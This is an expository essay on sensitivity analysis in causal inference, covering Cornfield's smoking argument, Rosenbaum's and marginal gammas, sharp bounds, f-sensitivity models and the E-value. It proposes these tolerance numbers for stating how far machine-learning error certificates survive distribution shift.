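# Sensitivity parameters from causal inference as tolerance measures for machine-learning guarantees

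## What a statistical guarantee assumes and what a tolerance number reports

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be before a conclusion that depends on it fails. It developed in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, because researchers who observe people without experimenting on them cannot be sure they have recorded everything relevant. It usually produces a tolerance number, which is the size of violation up to which the conclusion holds and beyond which it may fail. Statistical guarantees for machine-learning models also depend on assumptions that nobody can check with the test data, and the tolerance numbers from causal inference can be adapted to them.

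### The assumption under a certificate

A certificate is a statement, proved from stated assumptions, that a model's error rate or coverage meets a given limit. (Coverage is the share of cases in which a set of predicted answers contains the right one.) The simplest certificate needs only a count of errors on test cases. If a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 test cases, its observed error rate is 5%, and a standard binomial calculation puts the true rate below about 5.4% with 95% confidence. For a user who can tolerate an error rate of 10%, that looks comfortably low. This classifier is the running example from here on.

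The calculation is sound if the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the classifier handles in use. Suppose the classifier sorts photographs, and in testing it gets 300 of 1,000 night scenes and 200 of 9,000 daytime scenes wrong. If 30% of a customer's photographs are night scenes, the error rate will be about 10.6%, which is over the limit, even though the classifier has not changed. Such a difference between the distribution behind the test data and the one in use is called a distribution shift.

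Testing on more photographs of the same kind does not help a customer whose photographs include the 30% of night scenes. It lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 5.4% towards 5.0%, but this customer's error rate is still 10.6%. The test results are the same for this customer as for one whose photographs resemble the test set, and they would be the same with ten million results instead of 10,000.

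An analyst could find the extra night scenes in the customer's unlabelled photographs and correct for them. The analyst would need correct labels from deployment to detect that the right answer for a given photograph has changed, or that errors depend on something the photographs do not show. With plenty of those labels, the analyst could measure the error rate directly and would have little use for a certificate.

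People who prove certificates therefore make assumptions that remove at least part of the difficulty. The most common is covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs may change but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) explain in a remark in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* that without such an assumption, a bound on the error needs an extra term that cannot be identified from unlabelled deployment data.

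*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers a question-answering system that may decline to answer. Its operator wants to promise that the system will answer at least a certain fraction of incoming questions, and that at most a certain fraction of its answers will be wrong. The operator has labelled questions from an old source and unlabelled ones from the new traffic. The paper assumes covariate shift, with no question more than B times as common in the new traffic as in the old. The practical version of the procedure sorts questions into cells fixed beforehand, estimates how much more common each cell has become, and reweights the old errors to match. It then computes pessimistic estimates of the error rate and the share of questions answered. If both meet the promised limits, it issues the certificate, and otherwise it refuses.

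Liu and colleagues prove that if only the ceiling B is known, no valid procedure can reliably certify every case that should be certified, however much labelled and unlabelled data it receives. The practical version therefore also assumes that the change is uniform within each cell. Even with this assumption, it is conservative. In an audit of 1,024 synthetic settings, it certified 8, while a version given the true ratios certified 583, and neither issued a false certificate. On a real transfer between two question-answering collections, the procedure issued no certificate.

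This kind of refusal happens when there is too little data or the guarantee cannot be met. It does not protect against a false assumption, because the user assumes covariate shift and chooses the value of B, and the unlabelled traffic would look the same if the correct answers had changed.

In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) report the same problem with a different certificate. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of models drawn at random from a learned distribution, and theirs also assumes covariate shift. In one case the bound held less often than it should, and its success rate across data splits varied with the size of the label shift, meaning the change in how common each label was. They take this as a sign that the assumption matters and that the certificate is sound, which seems fair. But they could detect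 the failure only because they had labels for the target data.

### Fixing a radius, or reporting where the bound breaks

A developer who accepts that some shift will come can decide in advance how much to allow for. The developer picks an ambiguity set, which is the set of distributions over which the guarantee has to hold, and proves the bound for all of them. The size of the set is its radius. One convenient way to measure it uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a case is in deployment than in the test data. For the night scenes above it is 3, since they go from 10% of cases to 30%. If no case has a ratio above B, then

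$$\text{error in use} \;\le\; B \times \text{error on the test distribution},$$

because even a shift that multiplies every error as much as possible can multiply it only B times. With B fixed at 1.5, the classifier's 5% can become at most 7.5%.

The certificate then depends on the assumption that ratios do not exceed 1.5. A user who expects ratios of up to 1.8 cannot tell from the certificate that their 10% limit would still hold.

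Such a bound can also rest on assumptions that its radius does not measure. Gokavarapu and colleagues measure shift as the average distance the test inputs must move to match the deployment inputs. They state that the error grows by at most this distance times a constant that measures how sharply the model's output changes with its input. Their proof has a gap because it treats the labels at one input as if they were also the labels at another. A model that always answers "no" has an output that never changes, so the stated bound implies that its error cannot grow. But if the inputs move to a region where the right answer is "yes", the model is wrong every time. The bound also needs the assumption that the labels change slowly from one input to the next.

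The alternative is to report the tipping point, which is the smallest shift at which the stated conclusion fails. The mathematics is the same, but the radius is solved for instead of chosen in advance. For the classifier, ignoring sampling error, the tipping point is a likelihood ratio of 2, since twice 5% is the 10% that the user can tolerate. The user who expects a ratio of 1.8 can see that the conclusion still holds, and the customer with three times as many night scenes can see that the guarantee does not extend to that shift.

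### The terms, from one table

The practice of reporting the breaking point is older than machine learning, and its vocabulary comes from medicine. The treatment is the thing whose effect is being studied, even if no doctor gave it, and the outcome is what it may affect. In Hammond and Horn's 1958 American study, tabulated in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the treatment is cigarette smoking and the outcome is lung cancer.

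| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 397 | 78,557 | 78,954 |
| Non-smokers | 51 | 108,778 | 108,829 |

The risk of lung cancer is 0.50% for smokers and 0.047% for non-smokers, and dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 10.7. Odds compare the number of people who have the outcome with the number who do not, so a smoker's odds of lung cancer are 397 to 78,557, or about 1 to 198. Odds and risk are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, but they differ when it is common. For example, a probability of 80% means odds of 4.

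The propensity score is the probability of being treated given the recorded covariates, such as age or income. The table records no covariates, so everyone in it has the same score of 42%, the overall share of smokers. An unmeasured confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both who is treated and the outcome. An example would be a gene that led people to smoke and also caused cancer, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried.

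To interpret a risk ratio as a causal effect, researchers usually assume that no unmeasured confounding remains after they adjust for the recorded covariates. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) notes that this assumption cannot be tested with observational data. It plays the same role in a causal study as the covariate shift assumption does in a certificate.

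### Cornfield's argument

Smokers had about nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers, but the statistician R. A. Fisher exploited that weakness by suggesting that a common cause, the individual's genotype, might incline some people both to smoke and to fall ill. Nobody had measured this genotype, so nobody could adjust for it. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered Fisher in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009) without measuring it. According to Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, Cornfield's group asked how strong a common cause would have to be to account for the whole association. Jin and colleagues recount that the group used a hormone as a stand-in for the unknown cause.

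Suppose, then, that smoking is harmless and the hormone does all the damage. Let $p_1$ be the share of smokers who produce it and $p_0$ the share of non-smokers, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the cancer risks with and without it. The risk ratio that a researcher would observe is

$$\frac{r_0 + p_1(r_1-r_0)}{r_0 + p_0(r_1-r_0)} \;\le\; \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The inequality holds because adding the same $r_0$ to the numerator and denominator can only move the ratio towards 1. To produce a risk ratio of nine, the hormone must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers have it, at least 90% of smokers must. If 12% of non-smokers have it, the hormone cannot explain the ratio, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. The observed ratio also cannot exceed $r_1/r_0$, so the hormone must multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine.

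Nine is the minimum, and it suffices only if people without the hormone never get lung cancer. A hormone that raised the risk twentyfold could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it were more than fifteen times as common among smokers. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) similarly criticizes current conventional methods for assuming that the hidden variable is perfectly aligned with the outcome, although real genetic associations are modest. A tolerance number describes the most damaging violation of a given size, and actual violations will usually do less harm.

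Before 1959, critics could object that some hidden factor might exist, and no study could exclude it. The 1959 argument persuaded people because it required critics to supply a factor of a definite and very large strength, and Cornfield and colleagues could say that no one had found or even suggested one. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, adds that the ratio for heavy smokers was about 60, which made finding a candidate even less likely. He also notes that the 1959 paper drew on animal experiments, consistent results across populations and study designs, and risks that rose with the amount smoked, and he thinks no single source of evidence could have settled the dispute. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls the study the first and arguably the most successful application of sensitivity analysis.

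Later evidence supported it. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, cite a study that matched 36,975 smokers with non-smokers and found a mortality ratio of 9.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.04 to 18.28. Even allowing for sampling error, a hidden gene would have had to be five times as common among smokers to explain this result. They also report that Fisher was half right, since geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking and, separately, lung cancer. But at a given level of smoking, two copies of the variant were associated with an odds ratio for lung cancer of only 1.7, far too small to explain a ninefold risk.

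The same authors also discuss a 1976 study in which Cameron and Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The treated patients lived about 160 days longer on average. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, unmeasured differences would have had to account for 100 days of survival to explain away the result. But the comparison left out the stage of the disease, doctors seem to have declared the treated patients terminal much earlier in their illness, and randomized trials later found no effect. A large tolerance is persuasive only if there is reason to think that the likely violations are smaller, as there was for smoking.

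### A name to watch, and the steps of the task

The best-known descendant of Cornfield's number is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. It measures how strongly a confounder would need to be associated with both treatment and outcome, as a risk ratio, to explain away an association. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives the example of a risk ratio of 3.6, whose E-value is 6.66. The e-value of sequential testing, usually written with a small letter, is an unrelated quantity. It measures evidence against a hypothesis as the winnings from a bet that should not make money on average if the hypothesis is true. Readers of work on certificates may meet the sequential-testing e-value first, because Liu and colleagues use it in one variant of their procedure.

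To give the classifier a tolerance number of its own, an analyst has to do the following.

1. State the claim and its limit. Here the claim is that the error rate in use stays at or below 10%.
2. Choose a measure of violation. Causal inference offers several, some on the scale of odds and some on the scale of risk ratios, and their numbers are not interchangeable.
3. Translate the measure to shift. A classifier has no treated and untreated patients, so something else has to play that part, such as whether a case ends up in the test data or in deployment.
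4. Compute the tipping point, with an allowance for the sampling error in 500 errors out of 10,000.
5. Benchmark it, that is, compare it with violations of known size, such as the threefold rise in night scenes.
6. Report it together with the measure, the limit and whatever assumptions remain.

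## Choosing a measure: bounds on the odds of selection

Cornfield's calculation dealt with one binary hidden cause, one binary outcome and no recorded covariates. Later statisticians wanted a measure that also handled covariates, sampling error and any type of outcome, without requiring a description of the hidden variable. The two measures in this section limit how far an unrecorded variable can change the odds of treatment. Both are often called gamma, but they can give different tolerance values for the same data.

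### Rosenbaum's gamma in matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed his measure, gamma ($\Gamma$), in 1987 for matched studies, in which the researcher pairs each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded covariates. $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which the odds of treatment may differ between two people with the same recorded covariates. If nothing unrecorded influenced who got the treatment, then $\Gamma = 1$ and each member of a pair was equally likely to be the treated one. At $\Gamma = 2$, unrecorded differences may have given one member twice the other's odds of treatment.

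To turn this into a p-value, let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the two members' odds of treatment. Exactly one of them got it, and the chances that it was the first or the second are in the ratio $o_1$ to $o_2$. Therefore

$$P(\text{the first member is the treated one}) = \frac{o_1}{o_1+o_2} \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

The hypothesis under test is that the treatment affects nobody. If the outcome is an event such as a heart attack, this means that the same people would have had one whoever got the treatment. Pairs in which both members or neither had the event are uninformative. In a discordant pair, exactly one member had the event, and the chance that this person is the treated one is at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. At worst, the number of discordant pairs in which the treated person had the event behaves like the number of heads from tossing a coin once per discordant pair, with that chance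 of heads. The worst-case p-value is the chance of getting at least as many heads as the study had pairs of this kind.

With a fair coin this is McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (Frazier, Heng and Zhou, 2026) gives the same construction for a wide class of paired tests, including those for continuous outcomes. Each pair then contributes an amount of fixed size, which is positive with probability $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$ and negative otherwise.

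Take a study with 100 discordant pairs, in 75 of which the treated person had the event. The worst-case p-value is

$$\sum_{k=75}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{100-k}.$$

| $\Gamma$ | Largest chance that the treated person has the event | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.0000003 |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.046 |
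| 2.018 | 0.669 | 0.050 |
| 2.5 | 0.714 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.55 |

The p-value passes 0.05 at a tipping point of $\Gamma = 2.018$. A hidden variable that doubled the odds of treatment could not make the result nonsignificant at the 5% level, but a slightly stronger one could. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* calls this tipping point by its usual name, the sensitivity value.

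For McNemar's test, the tipping point can be found directly because it equals the lower confidence limit for the ratio of the two kinds of discordant pair, here 75 to 25. Zhang and Small cited such a limit, 5.04, for matched smokers, at the stricter one-sided level of 2.5%.

Tipping points can vary widely within a single study. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* examines whether people's food purchases resemble those of the person they eat with. Its gammas at the 5% level range from 1.43 for buying a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for buying a condiment with lunch. A hidden difference that raised the odds of selection by half could explain the first result but would barely weaken the second.

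### Amplification: one gamma as two associations

In the worst case behind these p-values, the person in each discordant pair with the higher odds of treatment is also the one who has the event. Rosenbaum and Silber showed in 2009 how to restate the same gamma for a hidden variable that predicts the outcome less well, which they called amplification.

Suppose that one member of each discordant pair carries a hidden trait. The odds that the carrier is the treated one are $a$ to 1, and the odds that the carrier is the one with the event are $b$ to 1. If the treatment has no effect, these two things are independent given the trait. The treated person has the event either when the carrier is both treated and ill, or when the carrier is neither. The probability of this is $(ab+1)/\big((1+a)(1+b)\big)$, and writing it as odds gives

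$$\Gamma = \frac{ab+1}{a+b}.$$

A gamma of 2 can therefore describe a trait that triples the odds of treatment and raises the odds of the event fivefold, or the reverse, or one that multiplies both by 3.73. As $b$ grows without limit, $a$ falls to 2, which is the original worst case. Frazier and colleagues note that for a single outcome the worst-case p-value is the same either way, so amplification does not make a study more robust. It does give someone who knows the subject a number to compare with real variables.

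The formula also shows that gamma can never exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$. However strongly the chromosome 15 variant pushed people to smoke, it could not have produced a gamma above its odds ratio of 1.7 for lung cancer, and the matched smokers needed one above 5. (The E-value also describes a pair of equal associations, but as risk ratios.)

### Design sensitivity: what more pairs cannot buy

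If the study above had ten times as many discordant pairs, split in the same proportion, its tipping point would rise from 2.02 to about 2.7. With 10,000 discordant pairs, it would be about 2.9. It would never pass 3, because at $\Gamma = 3$ selection bias alone could produce the study's 75% split, even if the treatment had no effect.

This ceiling is the design sensitivity, which Rosenbaum (2004) introduced in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*. Yin and Small (2026) define it in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* using the power of a sensitivity analysis, the chance that the analysis rejects the hypothesis of no effect after allowing for a bias of $\Gamma$. As the number of pairs grows, this power tends to 1 if $\Gamma$ is below the design sensitivity and to 0 if $\Gamma$ is above it.

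*An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) notes that large observational studies are, in one sense, more susceptible to hidden bias than small ones. With enough data, sampling error becomes so small that even a slight bias appears as a statistically significant effect. The paper also shows that the power of a sensitivity analysis depends heavily on the choice of test. In a simulation with 500 matched pairs and an effect of three-quarters of a standard deviation, a sensitivity analysis using Wilcoxon's signed rank test, a common default, had a power of 2%. An adaptive test, which uses the data to choose its statistic and corrects for that choice, had a power of 87%.

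A low tipping point can therefore come from weak evidence or from a poor choice of test. Trying several tests and reporting the largest gamma doesn't solve this, because it brings back the multiple-testing problem that the adaptive test corrects for.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Many analysts weight their data instead of matching them, and for weighted data a different comparison is more convenient. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, compares a person's odds of treatment with the overall odds among people who have the same recorded covariates, where Rosenbaum compares two individuals. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, made it practical by adding an allowance for sampling error. With $x$ for the recorded covariates and $u$ for whatever went unrecorded,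 the condition is

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds of treatment given } x \text{ and } u}{\text{odds of treatment given } x} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

Many papers call this factor gamma too. Writing it as $\Lambda$, and calling it the marginal gamma, keeps it apart from Rosenbaum's.

If Rosenbaum's condition holds at some value $\Gamma$, the marginal condition holds at the same value. The overall probability of treatment given $x$ is an average of the individual probabilities, so the overall odds lie between the lowest and the highest individual odds. If those two extremes differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, every individual's odds are within a factor of $\Gamma$ of the overall odds.

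In the other direction, a marginal gamma of $\Lambda$ guarantees only that Rosenbaum's gamma is at most $\Lambda^2$, because one person may have $\Lambda$ times the overall odds and another $1/\Lambda$ times. This limit is reached when half the people have odds of treatment of 2 and the other half have odds of 1/2. Their probabilities of treatment are two-thirds and one-third, which average one-half, so the overall odds are 1. Everyone is within a factor of 2 of the overall odds, so the marginal gamma is 2, but the two groups' odds differ by a factor of 4, so Rosenbaum's gamma is 4.

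If instead only one person in a hundred has doubled odds, the overall odds barely change and both gammas are close to 2. Zhao and colleagues prove the general relation between the two gammas. Saying only that a study "tolerates a gamma of 2" is therefore ambiguous, because a marginal gamma of 2 can correspond to a Rosenbaum gamma anywhere from 2 to 4.

Rosenbaum's gamma and the marginal model also suit different questions. Analyses with gamma usually test whether the treatment affected anyone at all, and their confidence intervals usually assume that it affected everyone equally. The marginal model bounds the average effect and lets the effect vary from person to person. Zhao and colleagues also apply it to missing data, where the "treatment" is whether a person's answer reached the dataset. This is closer to the question of which cases reach a classifier's test set.

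### From bounded weights to a bounded effect

In inverse propensity weighting, a treated person whose propensity score is $e$ counts as $1/e$ people. She stands for herself and for $(1-e)/e$ untreated people like her. If a hidden variable could change her odds of treatment by a factor of up to $\Lambda$, the number of untreated people she ought to stand for is uncertain by the same factor, and her correct weight $w$ satisfies

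$$1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e} \;\le\; w \;\le\; 1+\Lambda\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

The analyst finds the lowest possible average outcome under treatment by giving small weights to treated people with high outcomes and large weights to those with low ones. Doing the opposite for the untreated gives the highest possible average without treatment. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the smallest average effect that the data and the chosen $\Lambda$ allow.

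Consider 1,000 people, half of them treated, with no recorded covariates. The event happens to 150 of the 500 treated people (30%) and to 100 of the 500 untreated (20%), so the treatment appears to raise the event rate by 10 percentage points. Since $e$ is one-half, each treated person stands for herself and for between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ untreated people. If everyone had been treated, there would have been at least $150 + 150/\Lambda$ events. If nobody had been, there would have been at most $100 + 100\Lambda$. The conclusion fails when these two numbers meet:

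$$150\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) = 100\,(1+\Lambda) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Lambda = 1.5.$$

At 1.5 both sides equal 250. This corresponds to a case in which the treatment does nothing and 250 of the 1,000 people were going to have the event anyway. Of these, 150 got the treatment and 100 did not, so their odds of treatment were 1.5. Of the other 750, 350 got it and 400 did not, so their odds were 0.875. The overall odds were 1, so the marginal gamma is 1.5. For the same data and hidden trait, Rosenbaum's gamma compares the two groups with each other and comes to 1.5/0.875, or about 1.71.

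For a table like this one, the tipping point on the marginal scale equals the risk ratio (30% over 20%), whatever share of people got the treatment, as long as the two rates add up to no more than 100%. On Rosenbaum's scale, it equals the odds ratio. For the 1958 smoking table, the marginal tipping point would be 10.7, which connects this result to Cornfield's inequality.

These figures ignore sampling error. With 1,000 people, the one-sided lower 95% confidence limit for the risk ratio is about 1.25, so a tipping point that allows for sampling error is nearer 1.25 than 1.5. This shortcut doesn't work when there are covariates to weight by. For that case, Zhao and colleagues resample the data many times, find the smallest and largest estimates that $\Lambda$ allows in each resample, and form an interval from a low percentile of the smallest estimates and a high percentile of the largest.

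In their simulations with 200 observations, the resulting 90% intervals performed well when everyone had a reasonable chance of being observed. When some people's chances were close to zero, the intervals missed too often, and they missed more often as $\Lambda$ increased. A few people then carry very large weights, which $\Lambda$ multiplies further.

### What the sharp bounds add

Zhao and colleagues calculated their extreme estimates differently from the method above. They let every weight range freely between its limits and then divided by their total. In the 30% and 20% example, their method puts the tipping point at 1.31 instead of 1.5. It does so using weights under which the 500 treated people stand for a population of about 1,073, although the study had only 1,000 people.

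Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, rule out such impossible weights by requiring the treated people's weights to add up to the size of the group within every group of people who share the same recorded covariates. With a continuous covariate such as age, this means infinitely many conditions. Tan noticed these conditions in 2006 but judged them too many to handle. Dorn and Guo prove that a single condition can replace them all.

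The average outcome under treatment is highest when treated people with outcomes above a cut-off get the largest permitted weight and those below it get the smallest. The weights add up correctly only if a fraction $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of the treated people are above the cut-off, so at $\Lambda = 2$ it separates the top third from the rest. It is therefore enough to estimate the cut-off for each covariate value and require the weighted average of the cut-offs to equal their true average. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that they contain exactly the values compatible with the data and the chosen $\Lambda$.

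How much this gains depends on the covariates. In one example of Dorn and Guo, the outcome is a recorded covariate plus noise with variance 1, and $\Lambda$ is 2. The sharp limits on the average outcome under treatment are ±0.27 regardless of the covariate. The earlier limits are at least ±0.27 times $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the covariate's variance, so they are at least twice as wide when that variance is 3 and can become as wide as one likes. For outcomes with normally distributed noise they also give a formula for the average effect:

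$$\text{estimated effect} \;\pm\; \frac{\Lambda^2-1}{\Lambda}\;\phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}\right)\right)\times \text{average noise},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal, and the noise is the standard deviation that remains after accounting for the covariates. At $\Lambda = 2$ the margin is 0.55 of that standard deviation. An effect smaller than this could be zero. The practical lesson is that good predictors of the outcome buy tolerance, because a hidden variable can only work on what they leave unexplained.

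Sharpness matters more for a tipping point than for most uses of a bound. As Dorn and Guo point out, loose limits may include zero only because they are loose, so an analyst who finds zero within the limits at a small $\Lambda$ could wrongly call the study fragile. If the analyst's model of the cut-offs is wrong, the bounds from Dorn and Guo's method are, if anything, too wide in large samples, which is the safe direction. In small samples they can be slightly too narrow. In one simulation with 500 observations, the nominal 90% intervals from a linear model of the cut-offs contained the whole range of possible effects 85.4% of the time, while the older method's intervals always did. The guarantees for the estimates also require a continuous outcome, although the formulas for the bounds hold for yes-or-no outcomes too, such as whether a classifier makes an error.

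### When confounding is severe in a small group

A bound on the odds has to cover the most confounded person in the population. Suppose 10,000 people have the same event rates as before, 30% among the 5,000 treated and 20% among the 5,000 untreated. If 100 of them carry a hidden trait that guarantees the event, and 95 of those carriers were treated, the carriers' odds of treatment are 95 to 5, or 19. The overall odds are 1, so the marginal gamma has to be at least 19.

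The actual bias is small. Among non-carriers, the event rates are 28.6% and 19.9%, and the average effect in the whole population is 8.6 percentage points instead of 10. But at $\Lambda = 19$, the sharp bounds include effects as extreme as a 42-point reduction in the event rate. These bounds are correct, since a bias that strong could in principle affect everyone, but they are useless to someone who worries only about a rare trait.

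The main objection to both gammas is that there may be no finite bound on the odds, even in ordinary-looking cases. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) gives an example in which the hidden variable follows a normal distribution and each unit increase in it multiplies the odds of treatment by the same factor. The odds then become arbitrarily extreme in the tails, so no finite gamma covers them and the analysis gives no information.

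The same problem appeared incidentally in simulations by Zhao and colleagues, who deliberately estimated the propensity score with a slightly wrong model. The error in the odds approached a factor of 1.9 at its worst but was negligible for most people. A $\Lambda$ of about 1.1 in three of the four settings and 1.2 in the fourth was enough for the bounds to contain the true answer.

The remedy that Jin and colleagues propose is to bound an average. Let $R$ be the odds of treatment given the recorded covariates divided by the odds given everything, so that $R$ is 1 for everyone when nothing is hidden. Choose a function $f$ that is convex and equals 0 at 1, such as $f(t) = t\log t$ or $f(t) = (t-1)^2$. The f-sensitivity model requires that

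$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(R)\,\big|\,x,\ \text{treated}\big] \le \rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(1/R)\,\big|\,x,\ \text{untreated}\big] \le \rho$$

for every value $x$ of the recorded covariates. A large departure now counts in proportion to how many people it affects. In the bell-curve case the average is finite. (With $f(t)=t\log t$, the printed values are about 0.2 when one standard deviation of the hidden variable multiplies the odds by 2.7, and 0.6 when it multiplies them by 7.4. The paper's own formula gives about 0.4 and 1.2, so a factor of 2 seems to have gone missing, which does not affect the argument.)

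For the rare trait above, the larger of the two averages is about 0.038. If that is the limit on $\rho$, the treatment can lower the event rate by at most about 2 points, compared with 42 under the bound on the odds. This limit is much tighter, but it still does not rule out a zero effect. The mild bias that explained away the 30% and 20% rates at a marginal gamma of 1.5 has an average of only 0.028, because it is small for everybody. A bound on the average that allows the rare, severe trait therefore also allows the mild, widespread bias, which distorts the result more in this example.

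The average is taken separately at each value of the recorded covariates, so a large $\rho$ is still needed if the severe confounding is all among, say, people over 90. The value of $\rho$ is also hard to interpret, and it changes with the choice of $f$. A doctor may have a view on whether an unrecorded habit could double the odds of getting a drug, but few people have a view on whether the average of $R\log R$ exceeds 0.03. The odds scale is therefore the better default in a report for readers such as doctors. An average bound is worth adding when the specific worry is a small, badly confounded group.

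### Several outcomes, several groups

Each of these measures applies to one claim at a time. Studies often make several claims, and a hidden variable can threaten some more than others. For example, an unrecorded taste for risk might predict both smoking and road accidents but have little to do with lung disease.

Several methods test all the outcomes of a matched study together, and part of their power comes from requiring a single arrangement of the hidden variable to explain every outcome. Frazier and colleagues examine what happens when that requirement is wrong. In one of their models, a common hidden variable has its own strength of association with each outcome, so $K$ outcomes need $K+1$ parameters. In the other, different hidden variables affect different outcomes, and each has its own influence on treatment. They find that the usual single gamma can understate how sensitive a conclusion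 is, which makes the reported tolerance too high. Even with the overall amount of confounding fixed, the power of the analysis depended on how the confounding was spread across the outcomes.

An analyst can avoid assuming a shared hidden variable by analysing each outcome separately and applying the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of outcomes. In the McNemar example with five outcomes, each test runs at the 1% level, and the tipping point for 75 out of 100 discordant pairs falls moderately, from 2.02 to about 1.74. With hundreds of outcomes it would fall much further.

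Yin and Small reduce the power lost by testing many outcomes. They split the data, using one part to pick promising outcomes and the other to test only those. Earlier researchers had chosen the split by rule of thumb. Yin and Small choose it by adding artificial effects to real data from untreated people and finding which split detects them most often at a given gamma. They found that power changes little near its maximum, so any split that achieves 95% of the best power is adequate. They applied the method to the effects of second-hand smoke on children's health.

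Sensitivity to hidden bias can differ between subgroups of people, as it can between outcomes. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* gives each subgroup its own hypothesis and its own sensitivity value. The analysis can then show that a finding tolerates a large hidden bias in one subgroup and almost none in another, which a single value for the whole study would not show.

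Using more outcomes, groups or values of gamma also takes more computing. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) places Rosenbaum's model, the marginal model and the f-sensitivity models in one general class. Each limits a distance between the distribution of the hidden variable among everyone with given covariates and its distribution among those of them who got a given treatment. Sharp bounds have closed formulas in only a few cases, chiefly the marginal model, and the rest require a new optimization for every dataset and every value of gamma.

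Javurek and colleagues instead train a neural network on synthetic datasets to predict the lower and upper bounds directly, which is orders of magnitude faster once training is done. This speed makes it practical to trace how a conclusion weakens as gamma grows. But the predicted bounds can be too narrow, so certifying a tipping point still requires computing the bounds themselves near the value of gamma where the conclusion fails.

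## Choosing a measure: the E-value and the dispute over it

Both gammas limit how strongly a hidden variable can affect treatment but allow it to predict the outcome perfectly. Cornfield's argument about the hormone set separate conditions on its link with treatment and its link with the outcome. The E-value follows Cornfield and describes a hidden variable by two risk ratios, one for each link. It is easy to compute, but epidemiologists disagree sharply about how useful it is.

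### The bounding factor

Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele derived the formula behind the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). It needs two numbers, both for people with the same recorded covariates. The first, $RR_{EU}$, is the largest factor by which any level of the hidden variable is more common among treated people than among untreated people. If 40% of mothers who use formula smoke and 20% of mothers who breastfeed do, and smoking is the hidden variable, this number is 2. The second, $RR_{UD}$, is the largest factor by which the risk of the outcome differs between two levels of the hidden variable, among either the treated or the untreated. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the hidden variable can inflate the risk ratio by at most the bounding factor

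$$B = \frac{RR_{EU}\times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU}+RR_{UD}-1}.$$

A yes-or-no trait shows where the formula comes from. Write $a$ for $RR_{EU}$ and $b$ for $RR_{UD}$, and suppose that the treatment does nothing. A share $p$ of the treated and $p/a$ of the untreated carry the trait, which multiplies the risk by $b$. A researcher would then observe a risk ratio of

$$\frac{1+p\,(b-1)}{1+\frac{p}{a}(b-1)},$$

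which rises with $p$. It is largest when $p=1$, so that every treated person carries the trait, and it then equals $ab/(a+b-1)$. The general proof covers any number of hidden variables with any number of levels, and it lets them affect treated and untreated people differently. Hence the title's claim to do without assumptions.

Cornfield-type conditions exist for risk differences as well as risk ratios, but those for risk differences weaken as the hidden variable takes more levels. *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding's textbook, gives this as the reason for focusing on the risk ratio, where the number of levels makes no difference.

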